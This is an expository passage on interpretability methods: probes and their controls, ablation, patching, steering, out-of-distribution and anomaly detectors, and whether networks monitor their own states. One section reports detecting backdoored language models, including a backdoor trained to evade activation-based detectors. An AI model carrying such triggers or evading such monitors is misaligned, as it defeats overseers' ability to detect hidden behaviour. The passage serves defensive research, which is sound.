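P(*y* = 1 | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Here *w* holds one weight per activation and *b* shifts the threshold. With two activations, *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the vector (2, 1) gives a weighted sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (1, 1) gives a sum of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Writing *p* for the probability, fitting means finding the *w* and *b* that minimise

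−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖².

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term, called regularization, keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly.

A probe's accuracy should be measured on inputs it was not trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit thousands of training labels even if they are random. Sheta and colleagues trained on 80% of their examples and tested on the other 20%. The test inputs also need to differ enough from the training inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that a brain decoder for cats and dogs must be tested on new cats and new dogs, since it could otherwise succeed by recognising particular images. Experimenters often report the result as an AUROC, which here compares the probe's scores for photographs with and without a cat.

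### When the label describes the network

To label a property of the network's own state, the experimenter has to run the network or interfere with it, because the photograph alone doesn't show that property.

The easiest labels to obtain come from the model's own errors. Dai and colleagues showed models a grid of cards with costs, weights and compatibility rules, and asked for a set of cards that met every constraint. They trained one kind of probe to predict whether a given card belonged to the solution, which depends only on the cards, and another, on the same activations, to predict whether the model was about to answer correctly, which also depends on what the model does with the cards. With eight cards shown as images, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 for membership and 0.52 to 0.61 for correctness.

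A probe trained to predict errors may detect difficulty instead. Models fail more often with eight cards than with four, so a probe that only counted the cards would seem to predict errors. Dai and colleagues controlled for this by fitting a separate probe for each number of cards. Even then, an error doesn't necessarily mean that a perceptual signal was weak, because their models often read every card correctly when asked about it and still chose an invalid set.

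Experimenters can also create the variation themselves. For example, they can run each photograph twice, once normally and once with the cat pattern at half strength, and label each run by the strength they set. No feature of the photograph can predict this label, because the photograph is the same in both runs. But a probe at a later layer may pick up the weakened pattern itself from the residual stream, rather than a separate state that represents its strength.

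Paired inputs that differ in one detail remove some confounds but not all. For their interventions, Dai and colleagues used pairs in which they had altered one card outside the solution so that it looked attractive but remained incompatible with the others. They kept only the pairs in which the model solved the original and failed the altered version. A probe trained to tell the two versions apart could not rely on anything they have in common, but it could succeed by detecting the attractive card rather than the failure.

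### Controls on the probe

A probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. For example, it could predict a word's part of speech by identifying the word and memorising its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

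On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached its score largely by memorising.

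*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a lookup table would be the best solution to a control task but not to real part-of-speech tagging, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on activations from a randomly initialised model, and accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the word can be identified from the activations as well as on the probe's capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard baseline.

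The random labels have to be tied to whatever feature the probe could memorise, which for internal states is often not the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed states along a chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering. Success rates differ between positions in the chain, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. One of the paper's controls assigns a fixed random label to each position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

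Sheta and colleagues used a simpler control, shuffling the labels across the whole dataset. Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that memorised all of them would score at chance on the test set. Beating this control shows that information is present, but it doesn't rule out memorising in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

A probe can also pick up a surface cue in the input. To control for this, researchers train a second classifier on the input alone, often on word counts weighted by how rare each word is (TF-IDF). In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene beat this baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned, and by much more afterwards. Without the baseline, researchers might have concluded from the early probes that the model had already decided.

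*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same control to probes for two labels. Probes for whether a model would answer correctly beat the best prompt-based predictor by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. Probes for whether it would refuse or make something up beat TF-IDF by 7.4 points. The second result is solid but unsurprising, since the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, and its late activations must encode the outcome somehow.

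A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes identified the targeted requirement 79% of the time. Classifiers based on word sequences or on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate network, did so about 62% of the time. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, requires comparisons with both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

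A network without randomness computes every activation from its input, so some function of the input predicts each activation perfectly. Beating any baseline therefore shows only that a probe decodes something beyond the features that particular baseline can extract, not beyond input features in general. This problem doesn't arise when the experimenter perturbs the network and uses the perturbation as the label, because the input stays fixed and so cannot predict the label.

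Choosing the layer where a probe scores best can also inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose 32 layers contain no information about the signal, and an experimenter tests a two-way probe on 100 examples at each. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, but if their errors were independent, the best would score about 60% by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Nested cross-validation removes it by choosing the layer within the training data. Dai and colleagues split their data into five parts and held out one at a time. They chose the layer using a four-way split of the rest, then tested the probe on the held-out part.

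### Information that nothing reads

A probe can pass all these controls and still find information that no later part of the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how fitting a probe without regularization can cause this. They fitted linear regressions, which predict a number rather than a category. Along each principal direction of the activations (the directions are uncorrelated across the dataset), the fitted weight is

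*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance and *n* the number of examples. Suppose a direction that the network uses has variance 4 and covariance 1, while an almost silent one has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. With λ = 0 their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the silent direction dominates the probe. If λ/*n* is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001.

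They tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open language model, by asking which decade of the twentieth century a named person was born in. For a direction *v* of length 1, they replaced one person's component along *v* with another's:

*h*′ = *h*_base + (*v*·*h*_source − *v*·*h*_base) *v*.

If the model uses *v* for birth years, its answer should move toward the second person's decade. Swapping along the unregularized probe's direction gave an average squared error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Training the probe with a suitable penalty lowered the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction directly on the outcomes of such swaps, reached 6.4.

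Held-out accuracy would have revealed the bad probe in Llama, but not in the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested. In that transformer, the unregularized probe predicted new examples about ten times better than the regularized one, yet moving activations along the unregularized probe's direction had almost no effect. They therefore recommend choosing the regularization strength λ by the effect of an intervention. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, and they leave the logistic version to later work.

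Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, many of the features it weights may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, with few active at once. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Across five repetitions, removing features high on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 10.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% for an equal number of features high only on the probe's list and 1.0% for random features. Removing a larger set of shared features raised the rate to 27%. They also checked that the model kept answering "True" or "False", since a broken model would change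 its answers too.

Poor decoding doesn't show that a network ignores information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, even though a probe could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily decode the count from the activations at those positions, but changing them had no effect on the answer.

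### Removing a decoded direction

The obvious test of use is to delete what the probe found and see whether the network does worse. For a probe direction *ŵ* of length 1, projection removes the activation's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*) *ŵ*.

Suppose a network writes (4, 3) when there is a cat and (−4, −3) when there isn't. A probe with *ŵ* = (1, 0) uses only the first number and is always right. Projecting out its direction leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the old probe fails, but a new probe that uses the second number is always right as well. The second probe's success is not evidence of a separate representation, because both probes use parts of the same signal. If the first probe had used the direction (0.8, 0.6), projecting it out would have left (0, 0) in both cases and nothing to decode.

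In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) makes the same point with a two-number example and then tests it, mostly on small sequence models that tracked whether a string had an odd number of ones or how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, removing the direction lowered a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although the information was still fully decodable.

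Jiang concludes that the size of the performance drop after removing a direction doesn't show whether the network needs the information. That is right, but a large drop does show that something downstream depends on the direction, provided that removing matched random directions doesn't produce a similar drop. Small drops are more misleading. In one pretrained model, removing a single direction had almost no effect, while removing all the linearly decodable information destroyed most of its performance.

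Researchers can remove more with an existing method called iterative nullspace projection. They train a probe, delete its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions is harmful in itself, so Jiang compared the result with deleting random subspaces of the same size. Deleting the decoded subspaces reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random ones reduced it by less than 3%. Information encoded nonlinearly may survive this method.

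A weak cat signal and a monitor's representation of that weakness would carry nearly the same information. If an experimenter projects out one "cat strength" direction and a later probe still predicts strength, the probe may be using what remains of the original signal rather than a monitor.

### Patching and steering

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Dai and colleagues patched failed runs with activations from the matching successful run and, as a control, from an unrelated successful run. For one model and four cards, replacing the activations at every prompt position after the first block of layers rescued 96% of the failures, while the control rescued 0%. At block 27, patching from the matching run rescued 3% and the control rescued 2%.

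The unrelated run rules out the possibility that any healthy activations would help. But replacing all the activations near the start of the network is almost the same as showing it the original cards, so the 96% is little evidence about which representation matters. Emneby and colleagues swapped a single direction, which is a much more specific test.

Patching and ablation can also give different results when both are correct. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealized network whose decision depends on the sum of several components' contributions. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. Zeroing either one leaves −0.5, so the answer stays "no" and neither component seems necessary. Replacing either one with +1 from another run makes the total +0.5 and flips the answer,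 so each is sufficient to change it. A network with two redundant copies of a monitor could give the same pair of results.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, and checks whether the output moves as predicted. A failure is informative only if the intervention could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a model at layer 20 toward different answers, with a step equal to 40% of the activation's length. The researchers had decided in advance to check that steering at the position where the model gives its answer would change that answer. It changed none of the 400 answers, so they correctly recorded the test as uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded signal.

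### Interventions outside the normal range

All these interventions can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and each moved activations away from their natural distribution.

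An unusual internal state is sometimes harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part. In other cases it activates a pathway that is normally inactive, and the network gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Ablation carries the same risk, since zero may be a very unusual value for an activation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on whether the experimenter substitutes zero, an average or a value from another input, a choice that papers often don't state.

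Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how easily experimenters could detect such errors. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. In one task, the models had to continue a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she". Measuring how far an intervened activation lay from its natural neighbours was worse than chance at identifying which successes on this task relied on a planted pathway. Distributed alignment search, which optimises for the right answer, readily found the pathways. When the planted pathway was one of the three kinds that pushed individual units outside their usual range, it accounted for 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task.

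Liu and Chen propose restricting later units to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappears. This test worked well when a pathway pushed individual units out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal. Hidden pathways therefore seem uncommon in ordinary interventions, as far as this test can detect, but a greater risk when an experimenter excludes those directions and keeps searching.

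### A graded scale of evidence

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ways researchers think about representations: as states that carry information, states that hold it in a useful or usable form, and states that the system actually uses. A claim about monitoring requires more than use, because a network may use a state that is only about its input, such as a photograph.

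| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the label on new inputs, with the layer chosen on training data, and beats a control task based on whatever it could memorise. |
| Decodable beyond input features | The probe also beats the strongest available predictor built from the input, or predicts the label when the input is fixed and only the internal state varies. |
| Causally used | Changing the decoded state within its natural range changes later processing as predicted, and by more than matched random changes do. |
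| Used as a monitor | The state follows a particular first-order state while the input is fixed, and changing it alone alters how the network treats that first-order state. |

A signal can meet a higher grade without meeting every lower one. An edge detector has a causal role in the network even though its activity is completely predictable from the image, and the counting transformers used information that a probe could barely decode. Baker and colleagues likewise say that their levels are not necessarily nested. However, a claim that a network monitors itself needs every kind of evidence in the table.

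The hardest part is showing that the network uses the state as information about its own signal. Suppose a state seems to encode that the cat pattern is unreliable. An experimenter could switch that state on while leaving the photograph and the cat pattern unchanged. If the state is a monitor, the network should rely less on the cat pattern, which lowers the probability of "cat" when the pattern favours a cat and raises it when the pattern counts against one. If the state is evidence against a cat, the probability should fall in both cases. If it encodes blur in the photograph, the network should become just as uncertain about a lorry in the same photograph.

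## How is a mismatch between layers measured?

Once an experimenter has a candidate monitor, the simplest way to measure mismatch is to decode both states on every input and count how often they disagree. The count includes disagreements caused by the probes' own mistakes, so the experimenter has to work out how many those mistakes could explain.

### The two-probe comparison

Suppose an image classifier represents "cat" or "dog" at layer 10, and a state at layer 30 encodes which of the two layer 10 represents. The experimenter trains one probe to decode the animal from layer-10 activations and another to decode, from layer-30 activations, what the later state encodes about layer 10. The experimenter then runs both probes on the same 1,000 new photographs.

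Say the probes disagree on 220 of 1,000 photographs, or 22%. The layer-10 probe misreads its layer on 5% of photographs and the layer-30 probe misreads its layer on 10%. Their errors can explain disagreement on at most 15% of the photographs, which would happen if they never erred on the same one. At least 7% of the photographs must therefore involve a real mismatch.

To derive this in general, let *F* be the content of the first-order state and *M* the content that the monitor attributes to it. Let *f* and *m* be what the two probes output. If both probes are right and the two states match, then *f* = *m*. So whenever the probes disagree, at least one probe is wrong or the states really differ, which gives

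P(*f* ≠ *m*) ≤ P(*f* ≠ *F*) + P(*m* ≠ *M*) + P(*F* ≠ *M*).

Writing *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the probes' error rates and rearranging,

P(true mismatch) ≥ P(observed disagreement) − *e*₁ − *e*₂.

The 7% lower bound holds even if the probes' errors are correlated. It is often below the true rate, because a probe's mistake can also hide a mismatch. If layer 10 represents a cat, the monitor encodes "dog" and the layer-10 probe wrongly outputs "dog", the probes agree despite the mismatch. By the same reasoning, the true rate is at most 22 + 5 + 10 = 37%. The estimates also have sampling error. If the experimenter measured each error rate on only 200 photographs, the standard error of the 7% would be about 3 points, and the result would only just exclude zero.

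The number of mismatches alone cannot identify a monitor. The probes may agree without a monitor because the layer-30 probe reads the layer-10 signal directly from the residual stream. They may also disagree because the network corrected itself. If layer 10 represents a dog and later layers find evidence of a cat, layer 30 may encode "cat" as a better estimate of the photograph's content. This counts as a mismatch, although no state has misrepresented layer 10. To distinguish a representation of layer 10 from a representation of the photograph, the experimenter needs to train the second probe on runs in which the two differ in content.

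### Where the error rates come from

Researchers usually score a probe against the photograph's label, but the bound requires the probe's error rate against the network's internal state. The label and the state differ when the network is wrong. If a photograph shows a cat but layer 10 represents a dog, a probe that outputs "dog" has read the layer correctly but is scored as wrong. A probe that outputs "cat", perhaps from a trace of fur texture, has misread the layer but is scored as correct. The measured error rate can therefore be too high or too low, and if it is too low, the bound will overstate the mismatch.

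An experimenter knows the internal state for certain only after setting it, for example by patching in a cat pattern from another run. The experimenter can then check the probe's output against that known state. But a patched state may differ from the states the network reaches on its own, so the probe's error rate may be different on ordinary runs.

The error rates also have to hold on the inputs where the disagreements occur. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained probes to decode the number of objects in an image, from one to nine. They used ordinary images that the model had counted correctly, so the labels more plausibly matched its internal state. Then they applied the probes to edited images, such as an ostrich with three legs. In about half of the cases where a small Qwen model gave the familiar count instead of the real one,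 a probe at some intermediate layer gave the real count a probability above 50%.

Zhou and colleagues considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate, but they measured that accuracy on ordinary images. The probe may well do worse on unusual ones, such as an image of a three-legged ostrich. An image also counted if any of the qualifying layers passed, so each image had several chances. The overall accuracy can also hide large differences between object counts, since the pool for this model contained 4,505 images with one object and only 53 with nine.

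Small changes in the error rates can change the conclusion. If the cat-and-dog probes' error rates doubled to 10% and 20% on the test photographs, their mistakes could explain up to 30 points of disagreement, so the observed 22% would not be evidence of a mismatch.

### Monitors of reliability

A monitor of reliability encodes a degree, so a single input can't show that it is wrong. If it encodes that the cat signal is 90% reliable and the signal turns out to be wrong, there is no contradiction, because a signal of that quality is wrong one time in ten. The experimenter instead groups inputs by the reliability the monitor encodes and checks how often the first-order state was correct in each group. For example:

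| Reliability the monitor encodes | Photographs | First-order state correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 80% |
| 70% | 300 | 70% |
| 50% | 200 | 60% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 points. A monitor that always encoded 73%, the overall share correct, would have no gap but would carry no information about any particular photograph. The experimenter therefore also needs a measure of discrimination, such as the Type-2 AUROC.

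A noisy probe can make a perfectly calibrated monitor look overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, as the monitor in this table does. Suppose half of the photographs in the top group belong in the 70% group but the probe misread them. The top group will then be correct 80% of the time, as in the table. Before attributing the pattern to the monitor, the experimenter has to know how often the probe puts an input in the wrong group, which again requires runs with a known internal state.

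The comparison concerns the first-order state, so judging correctness by the network's final answer would mix in mistakes made by later layers.

### Monitors of source

An experimenter can test a monitor of source by running the network with and without the input. If a cat pattern appears when there is no photograph, the network generated it, so a later state that encodes "this came from the image" is wrong. The experimenter counts these errors separately from those in which the monitor labels a signal from a real photograph as self-generated.

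This comparison has two weaknesses. Removing the photograph changes the input, so a probe may succeed just by detecting that the image is missing. And when the photograph is present, the network may still have based its answer on what such images usually contain rather than on this one.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, avoid the first weakness by probing only runs with an image and using runs without one to label the responses. If a vision-language model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, they label its original response "mirage-like", meaning that it may not have depended on the image. If the model says without the image that it can't answer, they label the original "non-mirage-like". If the model gives two confident but different answers, they label the original "ambiguous", because the image may have informed the answer or merely triggered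 a different guess.

To keep the wording from giving the label away, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for questions whose versions received both labels. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. On radiology images, an ordinary linear probe on a small model reached 75%, while a probe on the difference between the two members of a pair reached 97%. The higher figure shows that the members differ in a consistent way, but the second probe can't be used on a single run because it needs both members of a pair.

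Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a proxy for the source of an answer. If a model reads an answer off the image but could also have guessed it without the image, the response is labeled "mirage-like" even though the answer came from the image. They also tried counting ambiguous responses as mirage-like, which lowered probe accuracy substantially, and chose the scheme that the probes could decode better. Choosing labels this way is sensible for finding a signal, but it does little to establish that the signal concerns the answer's source.

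### Reading one variable at every layer

An experimenter who doesn't know which layers to compare can decode the same variable at every layer and look for where it changes. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 36 layers of a Qwen model and tracked the probabilities of the real count in the edited image and the familiar count. In many of the model's failures, the real count was more probable at an intermediate layer, but the familiar count became more probable later.

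This method can locate a change in content, but it doesn't test whether the network represents that change. A network might go from "three legs" to "two legs" without any part of it representing that the earlier signal was different. The trace can also mislead because each layer has its own probe. Held-out accuracy rose sharply only after layer 16, so if a count is missing at an earlier layer, the probe may have been unable to decode it. An apparent change between two layers may likewise come from a difference in how well their probes fit.

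### Differences between paired runs

Pairing each edited image with its original removes anything the two have in common. Let *s* be the probe's preference for the real count in the edited image over the familiar one, and *t* the same preference in the model's output. Zhou and colleagues calculated

*u* = *s*(edited) − *s*(original) and *v* = *t*(edited) − *t*(original)

for 197 pairs and tested whether *u* predicts *v*. A standing preference for "two" drops out of both differences. Over layers 12 to 23, a rise of one standard deviation in *u* went with a rise of only 0.12 in *v*, compared with 0.88 over layers 24 to 35.

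A strong relationship near the end of a network is partly expected because the last layers compute the output. The researchers therefore also copied the state at the prompt's final token from the edited run into the original run. Swapping after layer 26 shifted the output by 0.07, after layer 27 by 0.22, and after the last layer by 0.30, which is the whole average effect of the edit. The early swaps did little, but swapping the state at one position can miss a signal spread over many. Later layers could still read the original image from the unchanged states at the image's token positions.

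Subtraction also hides some mismatches. If a monitor always encodes a signal as 20% stronger than it is, the constant part of the error cancels, and a change in the signal produces nearly the right change in the monitor. Paired differences are better at finding a monitor that fails to follow its target than one that follows it with a consistent error.

### Planting a mismatch

An experimenter can also create a mismatch on purpose, for instance by halving the cat pattern at layer 10 while holding the layer-30 state at its original value. Concept injection, in which researchers add a vector for a concept and ask a language model whether it notices, tests a model's own reports in a similar way. Because the experimenter knows which runs contain a mismatch, it is possible to measure how often a method detects one (*d*) and how often it raises a false alarm (*a*). If the method then flags a share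 *o* of ordinary runs, the estimated true rate is

*q* = (*o* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

With 90% detection, 14% false alarms and 22% of ordinary runs flagged, the estimate is (0.22 − 0.14)/(0.90 − 0.14), or about 10.5%. Unlike the lower bound, this figure is right only if natural mismatches are as easy to detect as planted ones. Nobody can check that directly, and halving a pattern may produce a state that is unusually easy to detect.

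Researchers can also plant an anomaly through training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another, such as Bob. They then tested whether detectors trained on easy Alice prompts could identify when a model was using the faulty rule.

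In an earlier version of this task, all the normal prompts had one name and all the anomalous ones had another, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen in training. Detection was no better than before on every task except modular addition, and it was often much worse. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to behave differently on the anomalous prompts in three datasets, and Mistral 7B never learned to in two, so the researchers had to check each model before they could assume that it did.

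### Distance from the training data

Other detectors take a network's activations as input without being part of the network. Many are for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs that differ from the training data. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector *h* lies from the nearest class average in units of the usual spread:

*D*(*h*) = min over *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c).

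Here *μ*_c is the average activation for class *c* in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary and correlate within classes. Suppose two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. A vector 2 units from the average along the first has a score of 2²/4 = 1, while a vector 2 units away along the second has a score of 2²/0.25 = 16, because the second activation is rarely that far from its average.

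The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that many networks violate both assumptions. In these networks, short activation vectors receive low scores whatever the input, so a detector can accept a plain black image as normal. They address this by scaling every vector to length 1 before applying the formula. Across 44 image classifiers, with thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%.

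*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores and found that the best one depends on the type of network and on how unfamiliar the images are. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at predicting ordinary misclassifications, so detecting wrong answers calls for a different score than detecting unusual activations.

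Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. These scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, but a network isn't trained to learn the features that would make a new kind of input look unusual. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network represented dogs much as it represented cats, so the Mahalanobis score, which is computed from those representations, separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

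### Activation monitors in perception systems

Engineers who work on driving have built similar but simpler monitors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons were on or off for each training input. In use, their monitor raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons. *Outside the Box* (2019) draws boxes around the training activations of each class and rejects an input whose activations fall outside them. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) formalises a version that stores each neuron's lowest and highest training value. This version needs little computation but misses an unusual combination of values if each is within its own range. Hinkamp (2026), in *RangeAD*, still checks such ranges, doing so throughout the network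 as it processes an input.

More recent monitors can be trained to predict a particular failure. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied a detector that finds road users in laser scans but sometimes misses one without any outward sign. They summarised each channel's activations at selected layers with five statistics, including the mean and the maximum, and trained a small network to predict misses from sequences of these summaries. Using four successive scans instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. But to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, the best version would also raise a false alarm on 76% of the other scans.

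The monitor may be responding to how crowded the scene is. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance at predicting misses, and Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence. Statistics of the early layers would also reflect crowding. This doesn't matter much if the monitor is used only as an alarm, but it leaves doubt about whether the monitor is evidence of internal states, as with confidence that depends only on blur.

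### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a network produced through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. The experimenter supplies a trusted set of inputs on which the network is known to work normally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare each new input with this set by changing the network's weights slightly, many times over. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, the changes should affect them in similar ways. For a new input *x*, the network's own answer *ŷ*, and a trusted input *z* with its label, the score averages

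corr_w [loss(*z*; *w*), loss(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

over the trusted set, where *w* stands for the slightly altered weights. A low average suggests that the network processed *x* in some other way.

The method was tested on language models with planted backdoors, which make a model give a fixed hostile reply when the prompt contains a trigger. The table gives the method's AUROC for telling prompts with triggers from normal ones. For simple triggers, the results are from after the longest training.

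| Planted trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| The user's biography implies a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

Another activation-based detector still reached 0.910 on the last of these, so the evasive training didn't defeat every such method. The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to the hostile reply, which is nothing like the replies in the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues faced a harder problem because their models' faulty answers looked like ordinary ones. They found detectors that did well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none that worked across all models and tasks. On the non-arithmetic tasks, average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close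 to chance.

The method of Keenan and colleagues takes more computation than a distance score, which usually needs only one pass through the network. It also requires a trusted set whose internal processing is normal, and correct answers alone don't guarantee that. They propose using a low-compute activation-based detector to pick out suspicious cases and their own method to confirm them.

### Why an unusual state is not a self-monitor

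All these detectors are outside the network. They compare its activations or losses with records that an engineer collected, and no part of the network receives the result. An engineer could fit the Mahalanobis formula to a bridge's vibrations and get a useful alarm, but the alarm wouldn't be evidence that the bridge registers them.

A state can be unusual without being a mismatch. For example, a blurred photograph may produce an unusually weak cat pattern that a monitor correctly encodes as weak. A mismatch can also occur between two states that are each ordinary. Suppose the strength of the cat pattern and the strength that a later state encodes each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If the pattern's strength is 1.5 and the later state encodes −1.5, each value has an unremarkable Mahalanobis score of 2.25 when measured separately. Scoring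 the two together gives 45, compared with 2.4 if both are 1.5.

A detector applied to both layers at once could find candidate mismatches without a labelled example of one. But the comparison would be the engineer's, and the detector would also flag cases where two first-order features normally occur together but only one is present. To show that the network makes its own comparison, an experimenter would still have to intervene on a state inside it.

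## Do small networks form monitors of their own states?

Small networks make this kind of intervention easy because they have so few parts that a researcher can list what each part receives, remove any of them, and retrain the network many times. In most of this work, researchers build in a monitor and test what it contributes, but in one recent experiment, researchers gave networks only a task and looked for a monitor afterwards.

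### A second network that bets on the first

*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) began with a criticism by the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith that what an ordinary network learns is knowledge in the network but not knowledge for it. In the 1980s, for example, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one Italian and one English, so that "Maria" and "wife" produced "Roberto". Nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality, but the network's hidden units (those between input and output) came to encode it. The network could use this information only to name relatives. Cleeremans and colleagues proposed adding a second network that takes the first one's hidden units as its input.

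In Cleeremans and colleagues' first simulation, a network with 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units learned to recognise digits. A second network received a copy of the 5 hidden activations and learned to reproduce the activations of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network's error had fallen further from its starting level than the first network's had. The researchers conclude that the second network could extract information from the hidden units that the first couldn't yet use. The comparison is shaky because it sets errors on 35 outputs against errors on 10, and because five of the second network's targets were its own inputs.

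In their second simulation, the second network bet on whether the first had named a digit correctly. The first network had 7 input units for the segments of a digital display, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. The second received input from those 100 hidden units through 100 of its own and had two outputs, a high wager and a low one. The researchers trained it to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong.

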